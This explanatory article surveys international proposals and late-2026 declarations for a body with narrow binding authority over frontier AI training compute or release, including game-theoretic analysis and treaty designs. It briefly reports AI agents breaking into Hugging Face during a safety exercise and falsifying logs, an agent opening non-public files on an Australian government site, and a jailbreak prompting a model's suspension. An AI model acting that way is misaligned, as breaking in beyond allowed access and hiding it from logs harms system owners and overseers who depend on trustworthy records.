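# International bodies with narrow authority over frontier AI training compute or model release

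## What such a body would be, and what exists at the end of 2026

In an international body with narrow authority over frontier AI, states would give an organisation a few binding powers over the most capable AI models and keep all other powers over AI. The powers usually proposed are to cap or approve the largest training runs and to stop a model's release. Several groups have drafted full treaties for such a body, and the European Union already holds binding powers over AI models in its own market. As of late November 2026, though, no worldwide organisation has any such power. Governments have signed or announced a handful of declarations and dialogues, most of them since September.

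### Models, compute and release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers train one by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model handles text, code or images well. The weights are stored as a large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing equipment can run the model or train it further.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of work done, not speed. In a hypothetical training run, a developer uses 10,000 specialised chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run takes 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute appeals to people who write rules because a developer has to know it roughly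 in advance to book the chips, while the model's capabilities become clear only once it can be tested. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

The chips come from very few manufacturers. A large training run needs thousands of them, housed in data centres that supply power and cooling. The biggest data centres draw as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide completely. This is a major reason so many proposals begin with hardware.

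Release means making a model available outside the company that developed it. A company can offer the model as a service. Users then send requests to the company's computers, where the weights stay, and the company can restrict or withdraw access later. Some companies first open the service only to selected customers. A company can also publish the weights, but nobody can recall them after that.

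Harm can start during internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long series of steps without a person directing each one.) A body with power only over release would have had no authority over that exercise.

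### Kinds of authority

States can give up control of a decision by delegating it or by pooling it. When they delegate, they let an independent secretariat, board or court act for them, as when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. When they pool, they decide together by a vote that can bind even states that voted against. For example, nine of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council can bind every UN member if none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. An AI body could use both, with a council of states voting on the compute threshold and a secretariat applying it to each training run.

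An intergovernmental body leaves decisions with its member governments, and each government is usually bound only by what it has accepted. A supranational body can bind a member state, or persons within it, without that state's consent to each decision, because the state consented when it joined. The European Commission used this kind of power in 2019 to block the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, although the German and French governments both wanted it. An organisation can be supranational on one subject and intergovernmental on everything else, and the idea of a narrow authority would make little sense otherwise.

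The powers that a body might hold form a rough scale, on which each step takes more out of the hands of national governments:

1. Convene: call states together, for instance when a new model passes an agreed level of capability.
2. Set standards: write the tests, definitions and procedures that states or companies may adopt.
3. Inspect: send people or instruments to check that what a state or company has declared is true.
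4. Certify: find that a state's own regulation of its developers meets an agreed standard, or that it falls short.
5. Approve or stop: grant or refuse a licence for a training run or a release, or order a halt.
6. Allocate: divide a limited total, such as chips or training compute, among states or companies.
7. Own: hold the chips and the models itself, and do the frontier development.

A body's authority is binding when a state or company cannot lawfully act against its decision. The power to approve or stop qualifies. Inspection qualifies if states have given up the right to refuse inspectors, and certification qualifies if other members must act on a bad finding, for example by closing their markets to models from the state concerned. Allocation can also qualify, and it remains narrow if the body allocates only one thing. Convening and standard-setting normally don't bind states. Ownership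 is binding, but a body that develops the models itself is no longer narrow. The options for narrow binding authority therefore run from inspection to allocation.

### The Stubb–Støre Call

The closest thing to a proposal for such a body is a joint appeal that Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026. The text, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests. The first is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks. The second is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can draw on trusted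 evaluation. The third is that UN member states explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Convening and standard-setting are the two lowest steps on the scale. "Enable verification" might reach the third, but it could mean either inspectors or only agreed methods for states to check one another. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a body that would "verify compliance", which is stronger than the Call's wording supports. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026). The comparison suggests inspection but not a power to approve or stop, since the IAEA does not license reactors and cannot shut one down. The Call does not propose such a power either.

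The Call also does not bind its signatories. As the Hindustan Times (2026) noted, it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no compulsory testing regime. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, and the Call names no authority that would impose the requirement.

Press reports disagree about how many countries joined. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), its Finnish-language announcement, and the published list bears this out. Finland appears twice, through its president and its prime minister, and one of the 22 is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 states:

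- in Europe, Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova;
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Stanciuc, writing a day later from the Dutch government's version, gave 21 countries plus the Commission. That figure could come from counting Finland's two signatures separately, or from one late endorsement, since the Call stayed open. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gives "more than 20 countries", which looks like a mistake for more than 20 leaders.

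France was not among the launch signatories, although the French declaration of November cites the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign at launch either. The absence of the United States and China matters most for a body meant to control training runs, because the leading frontier developers are American and Chinese, so the signatories have no authority over them to transfer.

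UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call on the day it launched and repeated its request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In the same statement, he welcomed a brief on AI safety and loss of human control from the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel gives the UN expert assessment but is not a regulator.

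### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House published a fact sheet with two results on AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), these were a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump prefers to call super intelligence, with the next meeting due by November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. Only the two governments take part. The fact sheet did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

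Analysts described to VOA what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Before either government could report such a case, he said, it would need a domestic rule requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

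All of this is notification between two governments, with no role for a third party, although the reporting rules that Triolo describes would also be useful to an international body if one were created. VOA expected the next round around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November. In late November, it was still unconfirmed whether the round had taken place and, if so, what it had produced.

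Trump's position makes a larger American concession seem unlikely. The Jakarta Post reported that he had come out strongly against AI safety measures, and on the Saturday before the week of the summit he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, convened about 50 participants on 9 November, many of them by video link. The meeting ended with a declaration signed by governments and AI companies. According to *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But the states that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relays a statement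 from the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists as signatories four civil-society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The list had grown two weeks later, when Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders in a video message to a UN summit, according to the news agency dpa-AFX. The 18 leaders may represent fewer than 18 countries, because Macron counted people and the November list is of states. Finland's double signature in September shows that the two counts can differ.

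The Paris commitments are more detailed than those in the Stubb–Støre text. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color set them out:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to loss of control. They will publish the results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository.
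- The signatories will strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will disclose the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to interrupt their operation.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

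The promise to build in an interruption mechanism is the nearest any of these documents comes to a power to stop a model, but the developer controls the mechanism and no outside authority may order its use. The official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which fits cooperation among many actors better than a central regulator. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor sanctions. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain market access. If governments adopted this idea, the Call would gain some force, but through national market rules.

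Japan and Britain, two of the governments that attended the launch but did not sign there, have plans of their own. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured closer exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states might take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a top priority of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In September he said he wanted to broker a global agreement there.

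### Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. Guterres opened it by asking for an international framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible and independent oversight, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). His practical aims were modest: assessments that countries can compare, common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents, and more capacity for each country to test AI in its own setting. He did not assume that one model of regulation suits everyone.

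The outcome at the close was a call for member states "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as quoted by dpa-AFX. The call doesn't yet commit governments to anything, and it gives no power to the UN or a new agency. Guterres wants the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

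## Deciding whether an international body is needed

On 25 November, two days after the Bridgetown summit, a UN General Assembly committee voted on a draft resolution that would confirm the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected, but the committee approved the text by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Convening governments is the weakest power an international body could have, and 57 states still voted against the text, though some may have disliked the wording more than the idea. Anyone who wants a body with binding powers has to explain why a weaker arrangement would not be enough.

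### The case for binding authority

Supporters usually start with harm that crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council on 23 September that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave an example the same day when he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files. The site held statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. An Australian review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The damage was small, but it happened during a test that an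 American company ran before any customer could use the system, and Australia had no authority over that test.

A second argument is that governments will slow down only under a rule that binds their rivals at the same time. A government that caps only its own training runs bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while its rivals carry on and most of the danger remains. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio asked the Council for licensing of frontier AI. If each country licensed separately, the competitive problem would remain, because the country with the strictest rules would lose ground to the others.

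States without laboratories want some assurance that somebody competent has checked the models, because they will live with the effects but cannot inspect the developers. Interest among them has grown quickly. Five delegations mentioned AI at the General Assembly four years ago, and this year it came up in 128 of 194 statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council that the most important decisions should not rest with "labs in San Francisco alone".

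These arguments support different kinds of institution. Cross-border harm calls for shared warnings and perhaps shared rules. A state that wants assurance needs trustworthy test results, which it can get without a veto over anyone's model. Only the argument about unilateral restraint strictly requires a body with binding power.

When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Council, both proposed measures less demanding than an outside authority that could refuse a training run. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems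 that let states assess frontier models.

### The case against, and where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States objects first on grounds of sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence. He said American representatives would regulate for Americans and other governments should do the same for their own people, according to Anews's *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He also argued that nobody can govern a technology without understanding it, so the UN should help governments build expertise at home. A supporter of a central body could answer that expertise is scarce and that pooling it would serve small countries better than 190 separate offices, but countries could also pool expertise without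 giving the body binding power.

President Trump's own argument is about the American lead. He told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* in The Times of Israel. A common cap on training compute would hold back the leader more than the follower, because the leader would have to stop at the cap while the follower could continue until it caught up. Some American advocates of faster development see losing the race to China as an existential danger to the country's standing as a superpower, according to the Russian outlet CNews, citing Politico.

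China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He wanted states to form a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with institutions to protect peace and security. He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to seek digital hegemony, according to FinanzNachrichten's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had already called for a consensus on global AI governance in a speech a year earlier, according to the summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

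This falls well short of accepting a body that could stop a Chinese training run. Consensus normally gives every participant a veto, so the system Fu described sounds intergovernmental. He also asked countries to promote open-source ecosystems, which is hard to reconcile with a power to block the release of model weights. A country that is behind in AI has reason to favour rules that slow the leader, especially while the leader is certain to refuse them. Only a concrete offer, such as one to admit inspectors on equal terms, would show how much of its position China would hold to in negotiations.

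Critics also object that international bodies are slow to create. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect only in 1997, whereas a frontier model can become outdated within months. This objection applies more to founding a body than to running one, because a standing secretariat with delegated powers could decide on a single model quickly.

A single world regulator would be a single point of failure, but several national regulators are safer only if each can keep the harm from a dangerous model out of its own territory. Suppose, for illustration, that any regulator wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time. A single world regulator's mistake would affect everyone. If five independent national regulators with the same error rate must all approve the model, it gets through only about one time in 100,000. But if approval by any one of them is enough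 to release it worldwide, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Published weights are closer to this second case, because anyone can copy them across a border.

The last objection is that a body able to stop every developer would hold too much power, and that a government or company that captured it could suppress its competitors. Bengio also lists concentration of power as one of the three main threats from AI, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Both sides therefore fear concentrated power, opponents in a future global authority and supporters in the few companies and governments that already control frontier models. How far safeguards against abuse could reduce the danger from such a body depends on its mandate.

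### How Washington suspended two models

One state has already made a release decision for other states. In June 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model (The National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with certain safeguards lifted, to a much smaller group.

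Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need an individual licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, because American law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner at home as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

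The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's understanding that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Anthropic is an interested party, and no independent body has been able to weigh its account against the government's evidence.

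The legal basis was also unclear at first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one so broadly. The National Law Review said it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

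Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department began restoring access for selected users. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls altogether. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* (The Straits Times) quotes a further letter in which Lutnick set out these terms. Lutnick wrote on X that his agency had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026).

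The word "approve" is notable because Congress had not created a licensing system for AI models. The new practice also affected OpenAI, which delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first served a small group of vetted partners. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of "the government picking the customers". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

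The US suspension of Anthropic's models exposed foreign governments' dependence on American companies. A European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Researchers quoted in the article disagreed about how Europe should respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European investment in models, chips and computing on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with models like Anthropic's and should secure access through contracts backed by trade threats. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies had become a security weakness. The minister answered that Britain should develop technologies that others cannot do without, according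 to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

The episode complicates the cases for and against an international body. It weakens the American appeal to sovereignty, because an order that cut off people in every other country is hard to reconcile with the principle that each country regulates for its own people, though an American official could reply that every state may control its own exports. It also shows why outsiders might want a process with published reasons and a right of review. However, a national authority acted within a day and settled the matter in 18 days, which no existing UN procedure for AI could match. The remedies that Europeans proposed were mostly their own models or better contracts, and did not include an international regulator.

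### A game with two states

A simple game helps show when binding power matters. Two states, A and B, each choose to restrain their largest training runs or to race. The numbers measure how much each state values the outcome, with A's value first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

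A body that detects racing with probability *p* and imposes a penalty worth *F* reduces the average payoff from racing alone to 4 − *pF*. A prefers to keep restraining if this is no more than 3, which requires *pF* ≥ 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be worth at least 2. If they catch one in ten, it must be worth at least 10, which is two and a half times the original payoff from racing alone. Neither inspection nor a penalty has any effect in this game without the other. Once *pF* exceeds 1, neither state has to trust the other, because restraint is better even against a rival that races, with a payoff of 0 rather than 1 − *pF*.

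States can also supply the penalty themselves, without an international body, if they play the game repeatedly and each threatens to race forever after the other cheats. Let *d* be the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, and cheating is worth 4 now plus *d*/(1 − *d*) later, so restraint holds if *d* is at least one third. That condition is easy to meet, which is why many agreements survive without a court or a police force. However, it assumes that cheating is detected within one round and that there is a next round worth playing. If the winner of an AI race gained a permanent advantage, the threat to retaliate later would not deter cheating.

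If the payoff from racing alone is 2 instead of 4, each state prefers to restrain when the other does, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race when the other races, since 1 is more than 0. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so A restrains if *q* is at least one half. Each state therefore needs only enough reliable information to believe that the other is probably restraining. Inspectors or shared monitoring could help a great deal with this, and a power to punish would add little.

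Much of the dispute over a binding body is about how much racing alone is worth. A government that expects the first very powerful AI to bring military and economic dominance values it at 4 or higher, while one that fears losing control of its own system values it lower. If racing alone is worth 4 when all goes well and nothing after an accident, its average value drops below 3 once the chance of an accident exceeds one quarter. Research that changed governments' estimates of that chance could therefore partly substitute for a treaty.

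Those who want binding caps generally believe that the world is in the first game, in which laboratories and states push each other to race. Proposals for common tests and incident reports, like Altman's, make most sense in the second game. So does Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons, since few governments would expect to gain by breaking it alone. China's public position is compatible with either game. The Trump administration's statements suggest neither, because a country that is ahead and expects to win may prefer a race to mutual restraint. In that case, a treaty would have no mutual gain to protect, and the United States would have no reason to consent to a body that could impose any penalty. The body's design would matter to such a government only if it changed its view of the danger or of its lead.

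### Options short of a global body

National licensing with mutual recognition would leave every decision to national governments. Each state would test and license its own developers' models, and other states would accept the result if they trusted the tests. Aviation regulators work in much this way. Many countries relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after a second fatal crash in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator later ran its own review before letting it fly again. Governments would need to be more cautious about recognising foreign licences for AI, because they can ground an aircraft at their own airports but cannot recall published weights or shut down an agent that attacks their computers from abroad.

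National rules also differ widely. According to a comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, described in Biometric Update, the United States relies on a voluntary federal process, while California and the European Union impose binding duties. Fusco prefers a lighter system than licensing, in which developers would confidentially notify a regulator about a model with serious cyber capabilities, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. This system could work within one country and spread to others, but it would not bind a developer whose government declined to adopt it.

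A deal between the United States and China would need agreement only from the two governments with authority over the leading developers. Each would have to detect violations itself, through intelligence or agreed inspections, and supply its own penalty, most simply the threat to resume racing. The current dialogue and incident channel provide for neither. A serious limit would also have to address the tension between inspection and secrecy, and without a neutral third party, each side would have to trust evidence from its rival. Other countries would have no say, and the deal would lose its value if a third country caught up.

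A club of allies could start without China, agree on common tests, and deny chips and market access to outsiders who refused them. It would have leverage through hardware because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on leading chips. But those machines contain American components, so the club would struggle to use them against American developers without the United States as a member. If the United States joined, the club would have to overcome the memory of the June directive, which treated allied citizens like any other foreigners. The club would also give China another motive to build its own supply chain, which would erode the club's leverage over time.

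In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead of an agreement. They argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. Since every major power can expect this, none should try to gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think it already describes the position of the leading states. In the game, *p* comes from espionage and *F* from sabotage.

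Deterrence by threat of sabotage has the advantage that the penalty does not depend on a vote. But the analogy with nuclear weapons is limited, because a missile launch is unmistakable, while a training run that could give a rival dominance looks much like an ordinary one from outside. A state that misread a run could attack a data centre in peacetime. Sabotage might also cause only a delay if developers spread a run over several sites or kept copies of the weights. Deterrence could coexist with a narrow inspectorate, because a state that relied on deterrence would still benefit from agreed red lines and some way to reassure its rivals, such as inspection by a neutral body.

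### When states delegate

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), argue that governments use international organisations because they are centralised and independent. Centralisation gives states a stable place to negotiate and a staff to run common operations cheaply. Independence lets an organisation do what no single state could do credibly, such as supply neutral information, hold assets in trust or settle a dispute. A Chinese inspection team would meet resistance at an American data centre, and few people in Beijing would believe an American finding about a Chinese laboratory. International staff would have a better chance of getting access and being believed. Abbott and Snidal add that this independence is always partial, because powerful members can still restrict, ignore or dismantle an organisation.

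*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), by Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and colleagues, treats states as principals and the international body as their agent. States give the agent conditional authority, which they can limit or take back, in exchange for expertise, a way out of deadlock or a commitment that others will believe. The risk is that the agent may do less than the states want, or something different. States delegate more readily when specialised work brings large gains and when their own aims are similar. The gains are large for AI, because few governments can test a frontier model competently, but states' aims currently differ, as the exchange between Kratsios and Fu showed. On this theory, the most promising tasks to delegate are technical ones on which rivals share an aim, such as finding out whether a model can help a novice build a biological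 weapon.

States comply with most existing treaties and rarely punish each other, but *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) argues that this record does not show that strong enforcement is unnecessary. The paper measures an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply almost perfectly with a shallow agreement because it asks for little. A deeper agreement gives them more to gain from cheating, so it needs a larger penalty to survive. In the two-state game, a treaty that leaves only 0.1 to gain from cheating holds if *pF* is 0.1, a tenth of what full restraint requires.

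The governments and companies behind this autumn's declarations may well keep nearly all their promises to share test results and report incidents, but that would be poor evidence that they would also obey an unenforced cap on training compute. Adding penalties to a shallow agreement does not necessarily make it deep, because states that dislike the penalties can decline to join.

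## Choosing which power to hand over

A negotiator who wants a body with binding authority can start from several complete designs. Since 2023, researchers have proposed organisations that would certify governments, inspect data centres, pause development, ban large training runs or build the most capable models themselves. Some would deal only with governments, while others would put foreign inspectors in the building where a company starts a training run.

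### Certifying governments

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or models. It would check whether a state's regulation of frontier AI meets agreed minimum standards and whether the state enforces it. National regulators would oversee developers, except in countries that asked the organisation to monitor firms for them.

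A state that failed certification would lose trade, because other members would have laws against importing goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified states. They could also stop selling it specialised chips. The organisation itself could not fine anyone or halt a training run. Trager and colleagues suggest making such import laws a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate. Governments normally have to act together to punish a violator, and each would rather leave it to the others. This condition would make punishment the default unless governments acted together to prevent it.

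The proposal leaves oversight of companies to national regulators for two reasons. Governments with leading laboratories fear that foreign inspectors would take their technology, and a national regulator can react faster when a company breaks a standard. The approach has precedents in the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well states oversee air safety, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with the listed countries. The AI organisation's board would include technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier developers, partly to stop any of them from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate.

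Military and intelligence systems would be outside the scheme. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, expect these to need a different regulatory approach. The exclusion makes agreement easier, but it would also let a government avoid the organisation's standards by moving its most advanced project under its defence ministry.

Certification also requires states to agree on which models their regulation must cover. Outside the United States and China, states agree more on what regulation should address than on which models it should cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that almost every jurisdiction addresses the same four functions in similar terms. But of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical threshold to the definition.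 The others would have to rewrite their rules if the common standard were based on a compute threshold.

Certification suits a persistent failure to regulate much better than an emergency involving a single dangerous model. If American regulators let such a model through, the organisation could only decertify the United States. Members would then have to stop importing most American goods, because most would have AI somewhere in their supply chain. Governments would hesitate to do that over one model, and developers would know it.

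### An inspectorate linked to chip sales

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor projects as well as governments. It would develop safeguards (declarations, accounting and inspections), check that companies and data centres follow them, and promote research and access to AI. National regulators might one day have to approve large training runs in advance. The agency would not approve runs itself but would check that the national systems worked, at first using published documents and remote monitoring, and later by visiting the largest data centres.

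A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would penalise noncompliance. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, and would reconsider if the state complied. Belfield models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which makes exports of nuclear material depend on IAEA safeguards. He chose chips because they are scarce, expensive and quickly outdated, so a developer that loses access soon falls behind. He assumes that progress will keep depending on more compute, and accepts that the case for his design would be much weaker if it did not.

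Like the IAEA, the agency would both promote a technology and police it. Promotion gives poorer countries a reason to join, but the two tasks can conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both until Congress split it in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion had weakened its regulation. An AI agency that distributed computing power to its members might likewise hesitate to report a member that was also a valued partner.

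Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. He thinks it is more likely to be made up of American allies than to include China. In that case, its inspectors could not visit Chinese data centres, and the agency would do little about the rivalry that makes a binding body seem necessary. If China accepted verification, the chips agreement would at least let it buy hardware that American export controls blocked when Belfield was writing.

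At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman also suggested that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly to changing circumstances. His suggestion left most of the design open, including whether inspectors could enter OpenAI's own data centres and what would happen if they found a violation. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material, but an AI agency could count chips, training runs or finished models. The IAEA is also not an obvious example of speed, since, as Belfield points out, it agreed its model for inspections thirteen years after its founding.

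OpenAI made a more specific proposal in 2023. In *Governance of Superintelligence*, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment. At the Security Council this September, Altman asked for common standards and reporting channels, which are much weaker.

### A power to pause development

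*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under audits of the model and of the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments could introduce some of the measures immediately, and the structure could change as research improves. The restriction would be temporary, and a developer that passed its audits would lose little time.

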